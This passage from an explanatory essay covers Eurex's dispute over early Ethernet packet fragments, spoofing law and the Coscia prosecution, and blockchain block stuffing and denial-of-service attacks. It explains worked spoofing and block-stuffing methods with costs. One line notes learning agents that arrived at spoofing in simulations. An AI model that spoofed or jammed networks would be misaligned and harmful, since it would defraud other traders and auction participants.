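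The estimates of lost money need more caution. Mosaic extrapolated from the test to a shortfall of €75 million a year, and Global Trading later reported up to €100 million. Accounts differ on whether the €75 million was the shortfall across Mosaic's own strategies or the loss to market participants in general. Either way, the extrapolation assumes that the test results would carry over to other products and that rivals would not respond. If every fast firm adopted the method, most of the advantage would disappear.

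Another of Mosaic's arguments uses Eurex's published reaction times, according to *Déjà Queue*, a blog post summarising Mosaic's white paper by an analyst at Celent, a financial technology research firm. The fastest participants' times fell from 20 nanoseconds to two in three years, and some were below zero. These times exclude the minimum that the exchange's own equipment requires, so a negative one suggests that a participant began sending an order before receiving the news it was responding to.

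Stefan Schlamp, Eurex's head of quantitative analytics, has said that differences in cable length, random noise and rounding can produce negative values, which is plausible for small ones. In 2021, according to Deutsche Börse, two ports on the same market-data switch could also deliver the same message up to 10 nanoseconds apart. A firm on the earlier port could therefore have looked faster than it was.

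New switches in November 2024 reduced that difference to about 0.3 nanoseconds, and the cables now differ by at most 1.75 nanoseconds, so innocent explanations can account for less of any timing gap measured since then. A few orders one or two nanoseconds early would be weak evidence, but a regular cluster three to six nanoseconds early would strongly support Mosaic.

The fall in reaction times could reflect better equipment. In January 2021, around ten firms were within 75 nanoseconds of the minimum in the most active products. By February 2025, around ten were within 43 nanoseconds, and at that distance they didn't need any trick with preambles.

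### Eurex's defence

Eurex does not dispute that firms use the method. A spokeswoman told Global Trading that "AST is permitted on Eurex provided that the exchange rules are adhered to". Eurex mainly argues that firms could send the preamble and start marker without using up their allowance, because the limit covered Ethernet frames and both come before a frame.

This is a sound reading of the words. The Ethernet standard also treats the preamble as separate from the frame, and calls the two together a "packet".

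Mosaic points to other parts of the rulebook. Deutsche Börse's network guide requires firms to keep their traffic orderly, and its examples of misuse include systematically sending corrupted frames, such as shortened packets. Even messages meant for the discard range must be well formed. Mosaic also gave regulators an opinion from the University of New Hampshire's InterOperability Laboratory, which tests network equipment, that the packets did not comply with the Ethernet standard.

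Eurex can answer that these packets can't be corrupted frames because they aren't frames. This deals with the example, but it is a weaker answer to the general duty to use protocols in an orderly way, because it is hard to see what orderly purpose there could be in repeatedly starting packets and abandoning them. On the other hand, the guide opens by prohibiting behaviour that directly affects the exchange's trading and capture equipment (the devices that record traffic). A rule against disorderly traffic makes most sense as a way to protect the trading system, and Eurex maintains that the system was never in danger because the switches discard these packets before they reach it.

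The exchange also says that continuous monitoring and random checks found no abuse. Mosaic claims that the counters Eurex used to enforce the limit could not detect the fragments. In a December circular, Eurex (2025) said that it permitted firms to send custom patterns at the physical level of the network to reduce latency, that it had not yet set specific limits for them, and that it could now monitor traffic at that level with new software. Its earlier checks could confirm that firms kept to the frame limit, but they were probably not much use for finding out how many fragments firms sent.

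Eurex added that the practice accounts for a minor share of traded volume. That may well be true, but a firm could use it for a small number of trades and still win many of the most profitable races.

Mosaic also theorizes that Eurex would tolerate the method because it brings in more connection fees. Celent reports that the method requires three times the normal number of connections, at €72,000 each per year, so a firm that would otherwise need one would pay an extra €144,000 a year. Ten such firms would bring Eurex an extra €1.44 million a year, which seems a weak motive for an exchange to risk its reputation. Eurex told Celent that it treats all participants equally and that the allegations are unfounded.

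### Whether the fragments slow anyone down

The way the Eurex network handles the fragments suggests that the practice is not an infrastructure attack, although Mosaic told Celent that it is effectively a "hacking of the Eurex network".

Each firm has its own line into the switch. A fragment that contains only the first eight bytes ends before the destination address, so the switch can't forward it. The fragment therefore can't occupy the onward connection that firms share or add to the matching engine's queue. If Eurex is right that the switches discard all of this traffic, stopping it would not by itself make a rival's message travel faster.

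When one of the fragments turns into an order, that order reaches the shared connection first, and the rival may have to wait about 80 nanoseconds for it to pass. But any order that arrives first causes this delay, including one from a firm with a better chip. On the available evidence, the method is a way to get ahead of rivals, perhaps by breaking the rules. The older kind of speculative triggering, which Eurex regarded as permissible but burdensome, did more to slow rivals down.

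The assessment would change if the fragments overloaded a switch or interfered with the equipment that records traffic. Eurex evidently considers this possible, since it permits custom patterns only if they do not affect its trading and capture equipment. But Mosaic reportedly complained that its rivals got ahead, and its test measured how often it came first. Neither the complaint nor the test shows that Mosaic's own messages took longer to arrive.

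The complaint still matters. If some firms believe that a limit covers all their traffic and others believe that it covers only complete frames, the more cautious firms lose money because of their caution. Mosaic says the practice nearly made it insolvent. Losing races can ruin a firm even if nobody touches its systems, and the losses can result from unclear rules.

### The court and the regulators

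An authority of the German state of Hesse directly supervises Eurex. Mosaic, which describes the authority as a ten-person operation, went to court to make it intervene. In December 2024 the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden ruled that Mosaic had no standing, because under German exchange law the authority acts "solely in the public interest". The judges did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether the practice broke Eurex's rules.

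On 11 February 2025 Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and asked for "urgent intervention". The allegations became public the following month, when Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) reported that Mosaic believed the problem had lasted three years. ESMA acknowledged the complaint but declined to comment on it to Global Trading. Eurex said no authority had contacted it about the matter. In January 2026 Global Trading reported that Mosaic was accusing the Hesse authority of failing to supervise the exchange.

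The ruling makes enforcement depend heavily on Eurex and its supervisor. A competitor may be the first to notice that something is wrong, as Mosaic says it was, but it cannot force the supervisor to investigate. The chance of punishment in the earlier inequality therefore stays low whenever the exchange considers the conduct acceptable.

### From frames to packets

Eurex changed the limit on 20 April 2026 by replacing the word "Frames" with "Packets" in its *GTC Connection Agreement* (2026), the contract that firms accept when they connect. The numbers stayed at 30,000 a second and 600,000 a minute for each order-entry line.

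The change is larger than it looks because Eurex now counts every packet start, whether or not a full packet follows. Equipment on an Ethernet line sends data in coded blocks, and a special block marks the start of each packet. Eurex explained the new rule in the circular, where it also forbade sending packets in any way intended to get round the limits.

Market participants told Global Trading that this shuts down the technique. A Eurex spokesman rejected that description, saying that the circular "does not introduce a prohibition" and that the exchange was improving its monitoring and clarifying how it enforces existing limits.

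Both readings can be right. Eurex has not banned the practice, since a firm may still begin a packet early and abandon it. But every attempt now uses up part of the firm's allowance, and at 30,000 attempts a second the firm would have the start of a packet on the line only 0.02% of the time. Using three lines, timed so as not to overlap, would raise that only to 0.06%. The practice is now useful mainly to a firm that can guess within a very short interval when important data will arrive.

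In the circular, Eurex said it expected the change to affect only firms with ultra-low-latency strategies, such as those relying on the flags and discard addresses, and strongly recommended that they test their systems. This is another hint that the change had practical consequences, and it fits Mosaic's claim that fragments had been escaping the limit. It doesn't show how many firms sent fragments or how much those firms earned.

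Comparing reaction times from before and after 20 April 2026 could settle more of the argument. The impossibly early orders should largely disappear under the new limit if fragments produced them, but continue much as before if they came from noise, rounding and cables. The measurements in Deutsche Börse's March 2025 presentation can't help with this because they date from 14 months before the change. A comparison would have to allow for hardware upgrades, since changes to the exchange's own equipment have repeatedly changed the minimum reaction time.

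### Hong Kong and New York

Other exchanges have been stricter. Celent cites Pico, a company that connects trading firms to exchanges, as saying that many exchanges have introduced rules in the last few years against deliberately corrupting data or sending partial messages to gain speed. CME and Cboe are among them.

In January 2026 Global Trading reported that NYSE was taking a tougher stance than Eurex. By 20 February it was reporting that NYSE and Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX) had clarified a ban on corrupted speculative triggering. Cboe had by then joined them with a proposed rule, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) dates to 20 January.

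Clarifying a ban implies that the conduct was already forbidden, whereas Eurex says its rules allowed it. This difference weakens any suggestion that exchanges have to accept broken packets as a normal part of fast trading. It doesn't prove that Eurex misread its own rules, because each exchange has its own contracts and network. Eurex's approach still has a practical advantage, because the exchange can enforce a packet limit by counting packets, without having to establish why a firm sent them.

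## Spoofing: false orders that mislead rival trading programs

A spoofer's orders are complete and valid, unlike the fragments at Eurex, which never became orders. Anyone can trade against the spoofer's orders while they are in the book. Rivals' computers process these orders on time but still forecast the wrong price.

### Why programs forecast from the order book

If many more contracts are waiting to buy than to sell, the sell orders will probably run out first, and the price will then rise to the next offer. A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose there are B contracts at the highest bid and S at the lowest offer. At each step, either one contract leaves the sell side and one joins the buy side, or the reverse happens, with equal chances. The probability that the sell side runs out first is

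B / (B + S)

With 30 contracts to buy and 10 to sell, that is 75%. Real markets are less regular, so trading firms estimate the relationship from past data.

The forecast works because most people who offer to buy 30 contracts want them, and a spoofer exploits this. Public feeds generally don't name senders, so a program can't detect that a large order and a small one on the opposite side come from the same trader.

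### One round of spoofing

In this invented example, an oil futures contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a one-cent change in the price per barrel is worth $10 per contract. There is no news, and the order book is balanced. A rival's program treats the share of orders in the book that are buy orders as the chance of a price rise. It sells when the share is below 25% and buys when it is above 75%.

| Price | At the start | While the spoofer buys | While the spoofer sells |
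|---|---|---|---|
| $80.03 | 40 to sell | 140 to sell | 40 to sell |
| $80.02 | 30 to sell | 130 to sell | 30 to sell |
| $80.01 | none | none | 10 to sell |
| $80.00 | none | 10 to buy | none |
| $79.99 | 30 to buy | 30 to buy | 130 to buy |
| $79.98 | 40 to buy | 40 to buy | 140 to buy |
| **Share to buy** | **50%** | **23%** | **77%** |

The spoofer places a real order to buy 10 contracts at $80.00, then false orders to sell 200 contracts at $80.02 and $80.03. The rival's program now predicts that the price will fall, so it sells the spoofer 10 contracts at $80.00. The spoofer then cancels the false orders.

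The spoofer then does the reverse, placing a real order to sell 10 contracts at $80.01 and false orders to buy 200 at lower prices. The rival's program now predicts that the price will rise and buys the 10 contracts, and the spoofer again cancels its false orders.

The spoofer bought at $80.00 and sold at $80.01, earning $10 on each of 10 contracts, or $100 in total. The rival took the other side of both trades and lost $100. If two different firms each took one of the rival's trades, and the contract was worth $80.005 a barrel throughout, each firm lost $50.

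An honest market maker could also bid $80.00, offer at $80.01 and earn the cent. But it would have to wait for others to trade at those prices, and the market might move against it in the meantime. The spoofer's false orders attract a buyer or seller, whichever it needs, almost at once.

Spoofing is risky because somebody might trade with the false orders. Suppose a large buyer takes the 100 contracts at $80.02 just before oil jumps to $80.10. The spoofer loses $80 on each contract, or $8,000 in total, which is as much as it earns in 80 successful rounds. Its program therefore has to withdraw the false orders at the first sign that someone is trading with them, and a court can later read that instruction in the code.

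Rivals could protect themselves by ignoring large orders that have just arrived. But they would then react late to genuine large orders and lose money, because a difference of a few microseconds determines who trades.

### The American ban

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section, covers futures and swaps and defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". For shares, prosecutors and the SEC rely on more general laws against fraud and manipulation.

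The definition doesn't mention deception, prices or profit. Industry groups asked the CFTC, the futures regulator, to count an order as spoofing only if the trader meant to mislead others and exploit the deception. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), its guidance on the law, rejected a requirement of manipulative intent as contrary to the statute's wording. The guidance gives four examples of possible spoofing, in which a trader submits or cancels orders to:

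- overload an exchange's quotation system;
- delay another person's trades;
- create a false appearance of market depth (the quantity waiting to trade);
- push the price artificially up or down.

The oil example involves false depth and an attempt to move the price, whereas overloading a quotation system and delaying someone's trades are attacks on systems. Quote stuffing on an American futures exchange can therefore be spoofing in the legal sense, provided the sender intends to cancel. This is wider than the usual meaning of the word, but it follows from a definition that depends only on the intention to cancel. The CFTC included overloading and delay in its draft of March 2011, before it added the example about price movements.

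The ban leaves out much of the conduct in the earlier cases. Fragments like those at Eurex are hardly bids or offers, so the definition probably wouldn't cover them even on an American exchange. It doesn't cover accidental bursts either, since the CFTC does not treat even reckless trading as spoofing. But a single order placed with the required intent is enough for a violation, and the same statute lets the CFTC write rules against other disruptive practices.

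### Michael Coscia's two programs

The ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011. In August, the futures trader Michael Coscia started using two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which he had commissioned from the programmer Jeremiah Park. His conviction was the first under the anti-spoofing provision, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017).

*USA v. Michael Coscia*, an appeals court opinion by Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), describes one round of Coscia's trading in copper futures. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755 ($3.2755 a pound), which was above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand appeared to be climbing towards his offer, and somebody bought the five contracts. Coscia next bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. He bought his five contracts back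 one price step below where he had sold them, and his program immediately cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second.

A single round of spoofing can't have earned Coscia much. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, and one price step is a twentieth of a cent per pound, so a one-step gain on five contracts is worth $62.50. (A trial witness gave the step as half a thousandth of a cent, but apparently meant of a dollar.) At that rate, Coscia would have needed about 22,400 rounds to make the $1.4 million he earned in ten weeks. This fits the court's finding that he repeated the process tens of thousands of times, with more than 450,000 large orders.

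Three trading firms testified about their losses. Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour. Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets said his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". None of them could have known at the time who they were trading against, because the market is anonymous. Prosecutors linked the losses to Coscia by matching the firms' records with the user identities in his trading data.

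Some traders also testified that his activity drove them out of the market for a time. If many traders left, his $1.4 million understates the harm, because those who remained had fewer people to trade with.

Coscia argued that his gain was a poor measure of other people's losses because many futures traders have offsetting positions elsewhere. The court replied that a victim's insurance doesn't erase the damage. That is right, but it doesn't give a figure for the damage. The judges accepted Coscia's gain as a substitute because examining thousands of anonymous trades one by one would have been impractical.

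### How the code helped to prove intent

The prosecution had to show that when Coscia placed the large orders, he intended to cancel them. Park testified that Coscia wanted a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park had understood this to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms.

Park also explained that the program withdrew the large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), once the small order had traded in full, or as soon as a large order had traded in part.

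The rule about partial trades is especially hard to explain innocently. Somebody who wants to buy 50 contracts and has just received five is closer to what he wanted, but Coscia's program responded to a partial trade by cancelling its large orders. The small orders had no such rule. When the CFTC asked him about the difference, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the rule reduced his risk and that he had thought this was common sense, but the only risk it reduced was that of completing trades he claimed to want.

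Coscia said he used orders of such different sizes because, over years of watching the screen, he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. This is roughly the pattern in the forecasting model. Coscia created the lopsided book himself, though he could have used the pattern honestly by trading when he saw one.

The trading records supported Park:

| | Small orders | Large orders |
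|---|---|---|
| Share that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Share that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

The charges covered only his trading in Chicago, but the jury heard evidence from both exchanges. John Redman, a compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange, said that traders normally use orders of about one size, with one cancellation rate. The exchange had found nobody else in the period whose cancellation rates for small and large orders differed so much.

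This comparison is better evidence than a high cancellation rate would be. If Coscia had been cancelling because of news or changing prices, his small orders should also have rarely been filled. Large orders are harder to fill, but that can't plausibly explain a more than 400-fold difference in Chicago. Not all of his large orders were priced far from the market, either. In the copper example, his highest false bid was one price step below his own offer.

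Only 0.57% of his large orders lasted more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other participants ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

A jury convicted Coscia on all counts of spoofing and commodities fraud after a seven-day trial in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He defended himself against the fraud charges by arguing that his orders were real, since other traders could accept them and sometimes did. The appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017, agreeing with the government that this argument confused illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. As in the oil example, real orders can suggest demand that doesn't exist.

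### When honest traders cancel almost everything

Coscia also argued that the anti-spoofing law was too vague to be constitutional. An American criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not let police and prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily.

Coscia argued that the statute did not give fair notice because it put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to what the trade commonly called by that name, yet the trade had no agreed definition. There was also almost no legislative history to consult, and no CFTC rule. Judge Ripple answered that the statute defines the term in parentheses, so no other definition is needed. He contrasted this with a neighbouring ban on "wash sales", which has similar wording but no definition in parentheses.

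Coscia also argued that the law allowed arbitrary enforcement, because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from theirs. A market maker who posts 100 orders knows that she will probably cancel almost all of them. If the law treated expecting to cancel as intending to cancel, most high-frequency traders would be breaking it.

The court answered that Coscia's own conduct was so clearly within the ban that he couldn't complain about what might happen to a hypothetical trader. It also said the law limits whom prosecutors can charge, because they must prove that the trader had the prohibited intent when placing the order.

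The judges compared Coscia's orders with fill-or-kill orders, which are legal and cancel themselves if they can't trade immediately. They reasoned that honest orders are cancelled only if some later condition occurs, whereas a spoofer never intends to trade. The wording is a little loose, because Coscia's program also cancelled orders under set conditions. But it cancelled his large orders when they began to fill, whereas a fill-or-kill order is cancelled because it has failed to trade.

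A market maker and a spoofer may both cancel 98 orders out of 100, so the cancellation rate alone can't tell them apart. They differ in how they would react if somebody accepted an order the moment it arrived. The spoofer would be alarmed, while the market maker would usually be satisfied, since she chose the price. She cancels because the price has changed and the old order no longer suits her.

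Some cases are harder than Coscia's. The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, told the CFTC that traders sometimes order more than they need to make sure they get enough, then cancel the rest. Suppose a company needs 50 contracts, orders 100 and cancels the rest once it has 50. It expected from the start to cancel part of the order, but it wanted the trades. Under the CFTC's guidance, good-faith cancellations of this kind are lawful, but a partial fill doesn't automatically clear a trader. The guidance has no formula for cases where the company also hopes the larger order will move other people's prices. The CFTC would look at the market context and the company's pattern of trades and cancellations.

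Intention at the time of entry is a sound dividing line in principle, but investigators can't observe it directly. Coscia was an easy case because he had explained his plan to a programmer who later testified, and the plan survived as written rules. A trader who enters orders by hand leaves less evidence. Intention is even harder to establish when no human chose the strategy, as with learning agents that have arrived at spoofing in simulations, because it is unclear whose intention counts.

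Coscia took the vagueness argument to the Supreme Court. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), the Justice Department urged the Court to let the decision stand, and that May the Court declined to hear the case.

### Enforcement after Coscia

The CFTC brought about six market-manipulation cases a year from 2009 to 2017 and 26 the following year, according to a speech by its enforcement director, James McDonald, reported in Markets Media's *CFTC Ramps Up Anti-Spoofing* (2018). These totals include kinds of manipulation other than spoofing. In September 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay American authorities $920 million for years of spoofing by its traders in precious-metals and Treasury futures.

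Cases from 2025 and 2026 have been much smaller. Chmiel's *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties* (2025) reports that Ryan Cole agreed in August 2025 to pay more than $357,000 to settle SEC charges over false orders in thinly traded options. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup December 2025* (2026) describes another SEC settlement, with a trader who allegedly made about $373,885 from two years of spoofing. In May 2026 Sidney Lebental settled CFTC allegations of spoofing in Treasury futures, without admitting or denying them, for $200,000 and a one-month trading ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

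The CFTC reorganised its enforcement in 2025 and cut its specialised task forces from nine to two. *CFTC Enforcement*, a February 2026 memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists fraud, manipulation and direct harm to retail customers as the agency's new priorities. Spoofing fits these priorities, and the Lebental settlement shows that the CFTC still pursues it, at least on a modest scale.

In June 2026, Mingran Wang, founder of the small investment firm Greenroots Capital Management, pleaded guilty to securities fraud involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that he agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. The SEC's parallel case involved more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, certificates that let investors trade foreign companies' shares in the United States.

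A lone spoofer can operate more easily in a thin market because smaller false orders are enough to distort it. In the oil example, 200 false contracts overwhelmed a book of 140, but 20 would have had the same effect on a book of 14, with a tenth as much money at risk. Fewer professional firms may also be watching, although a large false order should stand out more. According to *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026), Wang's scheme ran for about three years, from October 2021 to November 2024. Coscia, who was trading against some of the fastest firms in the world, lasted ten weeks. Wang could receive up to five years in prison, which a trader can't treat as a business expense.

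## Blocking rival bidders in blockchain auctions

In a blockchain auction, the highest bidder can lose because its bid did not get into a block before the deadline.

### How a bid gets into a block

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain, adding one block at a time. Ethereum, the blockchain in most of these cases, also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. An auction can be a smart contract, and users bid by sending it transactions.

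Each step of computation uses "gas", and each block has a gas limit, which was 8 million in August 2018. Users offer a price per unit of gas, usually in gwei. One gwei is a billionth of an ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. A transaction that uses 400,000 gas at 5 gwei costs 0.002 ETH.

Each computer on the network keeps its own version of the mempool, a public waiting area for new transactions. Whoever produces the next block picks transactions from the mempool and usually takes the best-paying ones first. Miners produced Ethereum's blocks until 2022. Since then, validators, who put up a deposit of ETH, have taken turns producing them.

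### Fomo3D

Fomo3D was a gambling game in which players bought "keys" while a clock counted down from 24 hours. Each purchase added 30 seconds. When the clock reached zero, the last buyer won 48% of the pot, according to *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025). Players programmed bots to buy keys, and many people thought the game would never end. The first round ended on 22 August 2018, and the winner collected 10,469 ETH.

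*SoK* (Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark, 2019), a survey of attacks on blockchain applications, describes how it happened. With about three minutes left, the winner bought a key and then sent high-fee transactions to their own contracts. The contracts ran pointless computation that filled the blocks, leaving no room for anyone else's purchase. The survey classes this as a suppression attack because the winner had no interest in the transactions themselves. Three minutes of empty blocks would have had the same effect. This kind of attack is more commonly called block stuffing.

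*The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* (2018) reconstructs the last blocks from the public record. Buying a key took roughly 300,000 to 500,000 gas, so the winner only had to leave less gas than that in each block to keep rivals from buying one.

| Block | Gas the winner used | What else was in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 6191906 | 8,000,000 | Nothing |
| 6191907 | 7,600,000 | A rival's attempt to buy a key, which failed |
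| 6191908 | 7,970,000 | One small transfer |
| 6191909 | Very little | The same rival's second attempt, after the clock had run out |

Sources disagree about the length of the attack. The winner's last purchase was in block 6191896 and the round ended in block 6191909. The 12 blocks in between took 175 seconds, and Vice found that the winner's transactions dominated only the last six. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) gives the length as 66 blocks, but it counts up to block 6191962. A developer of the game told Vice that the winner only withdrew the prize in that block, some time after the round had ended.

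The winner paid 501 gwei per unit of gas, or about 4 ETH for a full block. Filling all 12 blocks would have cost about 48 ETH. The developers estimated the cost at 40 to 50 ETH, then worth $11,000 to $13,800. That figure may be too high for the stuffing alone, since the first six blocks were not full, but the winner had probably also spent money on tests.

Even at 50 ETH, the prize was about 200 times the cost. Under the earlier profit condition, the attack was worthwhile if it raised the winner's chance by more than half a percentage point. The winner apparently risked no penalty either, because the developer regarded the manoeuvre as part of the game.

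Defending against the attack should have been much cheaper than carrying it out. The winner had to buy whole blocks at 4 ETH each, while a rival needed space for only one purchase, which would have cost about 0.2 ETH at a slightly higher gas price. One rival outbid the winner at 5,560 gwei and got into block 6191907, but the purchase failed because the rival had set its gas limit too low. The rival's second attempt came too late and triggered the payout to the winner. The two attempts cost the rival 3.8 ETH in fees.

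The attack worked because the other players were badly prepared. The developer thought the winner had studied the bots and waited until no humans were playing. The winner also had some luck, because if someone else's purchase had come just after the winner's in the same block, the stuffing would have protected that person's lead instead.

Similar attacks ended the next two rounds, for prizes of 3,264 and 376 ETH. *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* suggests that people lost interest once they knew how someone would win.

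Qin and colleagues looked for other cases from December 2018 to August 2021 by searching for runs of at least five blocks in which one address used more than 80% of the gas. They found 333. Most lasted one or two minutes and cost 8 ETH on average. Four were attacks on two imitations of Fomo3D and cost 2.4 to 3.7 ETH each.

Many of the others may not have been attacks. The seven longest involved NFTs (tokens that represent unique items such as digital art), and Qin and colleagues could not tell how anyone would have profited from the blockage. In another case, 203 addresses crowded into a lottery that split its prize among the last 50 buyers. As with quote stuffing, heavy traffic from one source does not by itself show that anyone meant to obstruct others.

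### The zero bids at MakerDAO

MakerDAO is a lending system built from smart contracts. In March 2020, its borrowers had to lock up ETH worth at least 150% of their loan, which they received in DAI, a token meant to stay at one dollar. If the collateral's value fell below that level, the system auctioned it to recover the loan. Programs called keepers placed the bids. Each new bid started a ten-minute clock, and the bidder won if nobody bid more in that time, much as in Fomo3D.

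On 12 March, during the market panic at the start of the pandemic, ETH lost 43% of its value within hours. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* explains that MakerDAO's price feed fell behind. When the feed caught up, its reported price dropped more than 20% at once, and many loans went to auction together.

Bids of zero won 1,462 of the 3,994 auctions, according to *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday*, an analysis by the mempool-monitoring company Blocknative. Borrowers lost $8.32 million of collateral in about 12 hours, or roughly $5,700 per zero-bid auction.

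Suppose a borrower owed 100 DAI and had $140 of ETH locked up. In a competitive auction, a keeper would have repaid the 100 DAI in exchange for part of the ETH, and the borrower would have got back most of the rest. When the winning bid was zero, the borrower lost all $140 and nobody repaid the loan. Glassnode estimated that this left over $4.5 million of DAI without backing. MakerDAO covered the gap by creating and selling new MKR, its governance token, in lots of 50,000 DAI, as The Block (2020) reported. This shrank existing MKR owners' share of the total, so they bore part of the loss.

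Some keepers did try to bid but failed because of how Ethereum numbers transactions. Each account's transactions carry consecutive numbers, and blocks must include them in that order. A full mempool discards the transactions with the lowest fees. If it discards an account's transaction 57, transactions 58 and 59 can't be included in a block until 57 is, however high their fees.

Blocknative traced this in auction 1866:

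- At 15:59:50 UTC a bot bid zero and offered 200 gwei for gas. The bid was in a block 26 seconds later.
- At 16:08:01, about two minutes before the deadline, a keeper made a much higher bid and offered 450 gwei. It got stuck behind an earlier bid that the network had discarded.
- At 16:15:31 the keeper tried again at 4,500 gwei. The same gap stopped this bid, and the auction had already closed.

In Fomo3D, a rival could still get a transaction into a crowded block by paying enough. This keeper could not do that at any price until it replaced the missing transaction, and many trading programs were not written to check for missing transactions.

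### Did somebody jam the network on purpose?

Blocknative argues that the MakerDAO liquidations were "an engineered event". Its main evidence is a group of bots it calls Hammerbots, which flooded the mempool with transactions at about 5 gwei when a transaction needed 30 gwei or more to get into a block.

Anyone who replaces a waiting transaction normally has to raise the fee by at least 10%, which makes flooding expensive. The Hammerbots avoided this by waiting until the crowded mempools had discarded their transactions, or guessing when that would happen, and then sending slightly altered copies. The computers kept no record of what they had discarded, so they accepted the copies as new. One account sent 418 versions of a single transaction in under an hour. Blocknative counted more than 20 suspicious addresses in the minute after 09:05 UTC.

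This is good evidence that bots made the congestion worse, but weaker evidence that they did so to win auctions. The flood that Blocknative describes in most detail began seven hours before auction 1866, and Blocknative accepts that much of the activity came earlier in the day. It also mentions an innocent explanation, "backrunning", in which a bot tries to place its transaction directly behind someone else's to profit from the price change. Such a bot might resend the same transaction many times without raising the fee. The account with 418 versions eventually raised its fee and got the transaction into a block, which would be odd if its owner only wanted to cause congestion.

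The biggest gap is that no one has published a link between the Hammerbots and the auction winners. In the Fomo3D case, money transfers connected the accounts that filled the blocks to the winner's main account. Blocknative lists the suspicious addresses but doesn't connect them to the zero bidders, and it calls its findings "in-process". ForkLog reported that analysts had identified a test attack on 8 March, four days earlier, but had found no evidence that the attackers were involved in the market crash.

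Much of what happened also has ordinary explanations. People were rushing to sell, and Consensys, an Ethereum software company, reports average gas prices of 78 and 85 gwei on 12 and 13 March, compared with about 12 in the following days. DeFi Saver, which makes tools for MakerDAO borrowers, blamed a shortage of keepers, who eventually ran out of money. MakerDAO's account, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), calls the events a "near-perfect storm of externalities".

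The zero bidders took advantage of network congestion, but nobody has shown that they caused it. Bidding zero does not stop anyone else from bidding. If the bidders merely noticed that their competitors had stopped bidding, they exploited MakerDAO's auction rules without attacking their rivals.

### Exhausting the computers that build blocks

Block stuffing is expensive because the attacker pays for all the gas it uses. It would be much cheaper to give block producers work that they can't charge for. Users pay a fee only if their transaction enters a block, but producers often have to run a transaction to find out whether they can include it.

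Ethereum now divides this work among several groups. Searchers look for profitable trades, builders assemble whole blocks, and relays pass the most valuable blocks to the proposer, the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum* (Yaish, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to attack all of these groups.

Their first attack targets builders and proposers who obey American sanctions. It uses transactions that take a long time to run and turn out only at the end to involve a sanctioned address. A compliant producer has to throw them away unpaid. For everybody else the transactions run quickly, so the attacker pays little if one gets into a block. The expected cost in dollars is

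cost = 27.13 + 5.30 · n · b · (1 − a)

where n is the number of transactions per block, b the number of blocks and a the share of validators who comply with the sanctions. In the tests, 140 transactions were enough to make a victim produce empty blocks. With a at 53%, the figure Yaish and colleagues used, attacking for one block costs $376. If nobody complied it would cost about $770, and if everybody did, only $27.

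A second attack pushes other people's transactions out of a victim's mempool. The third damages a searcher's reputation with Flashbots, a company that gives priority to searchers with a good record. It would cost about $9,800 to drag an average searcher below 60% of its competitors, but over $42 million to push the most successful one out of the top half, so the method threatens newcomers more than established firms.

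These results come from a private test network, and the cost estimates leave out the difficulty of delivering so many transactions quickly. The results show that the attacks can work, but they don't show whether anyone has used them against a competitor.

The next proposer has a clear motive, though, because the profitable transactions left out of an empty block are still waiting when its turn comes. Ethereum publishes the order of proposers in advance, so a validator can see whose turn comes just before its own. At the exchange rate in the study, $376 is about 0.18 ETH, so the attack would be profitable if it brought the next proposer more than that in extra fees. A validator who is about to propose a block can also flood others at almost no cost by sending transactions from an account and then emptying the account at the start of its own block, which makes them all invalid.

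Attacking one proposer may not be enough, because the proposer won't publish an empty block if it can buy a finished one from a builder that the attacker missed. Builders compete for every block, so they are more natural targets for one another. A builder that slows a competitor can keep valuable transactions for its own block.

On blockchains that still rely on mining, an attacker may be able to use the reward system to discourage other miners from taking part, without overloading them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and the Technion devised this method, which The Block reported on in 2020. It needs 21% of the network's mining power, so only very large miners could use it.

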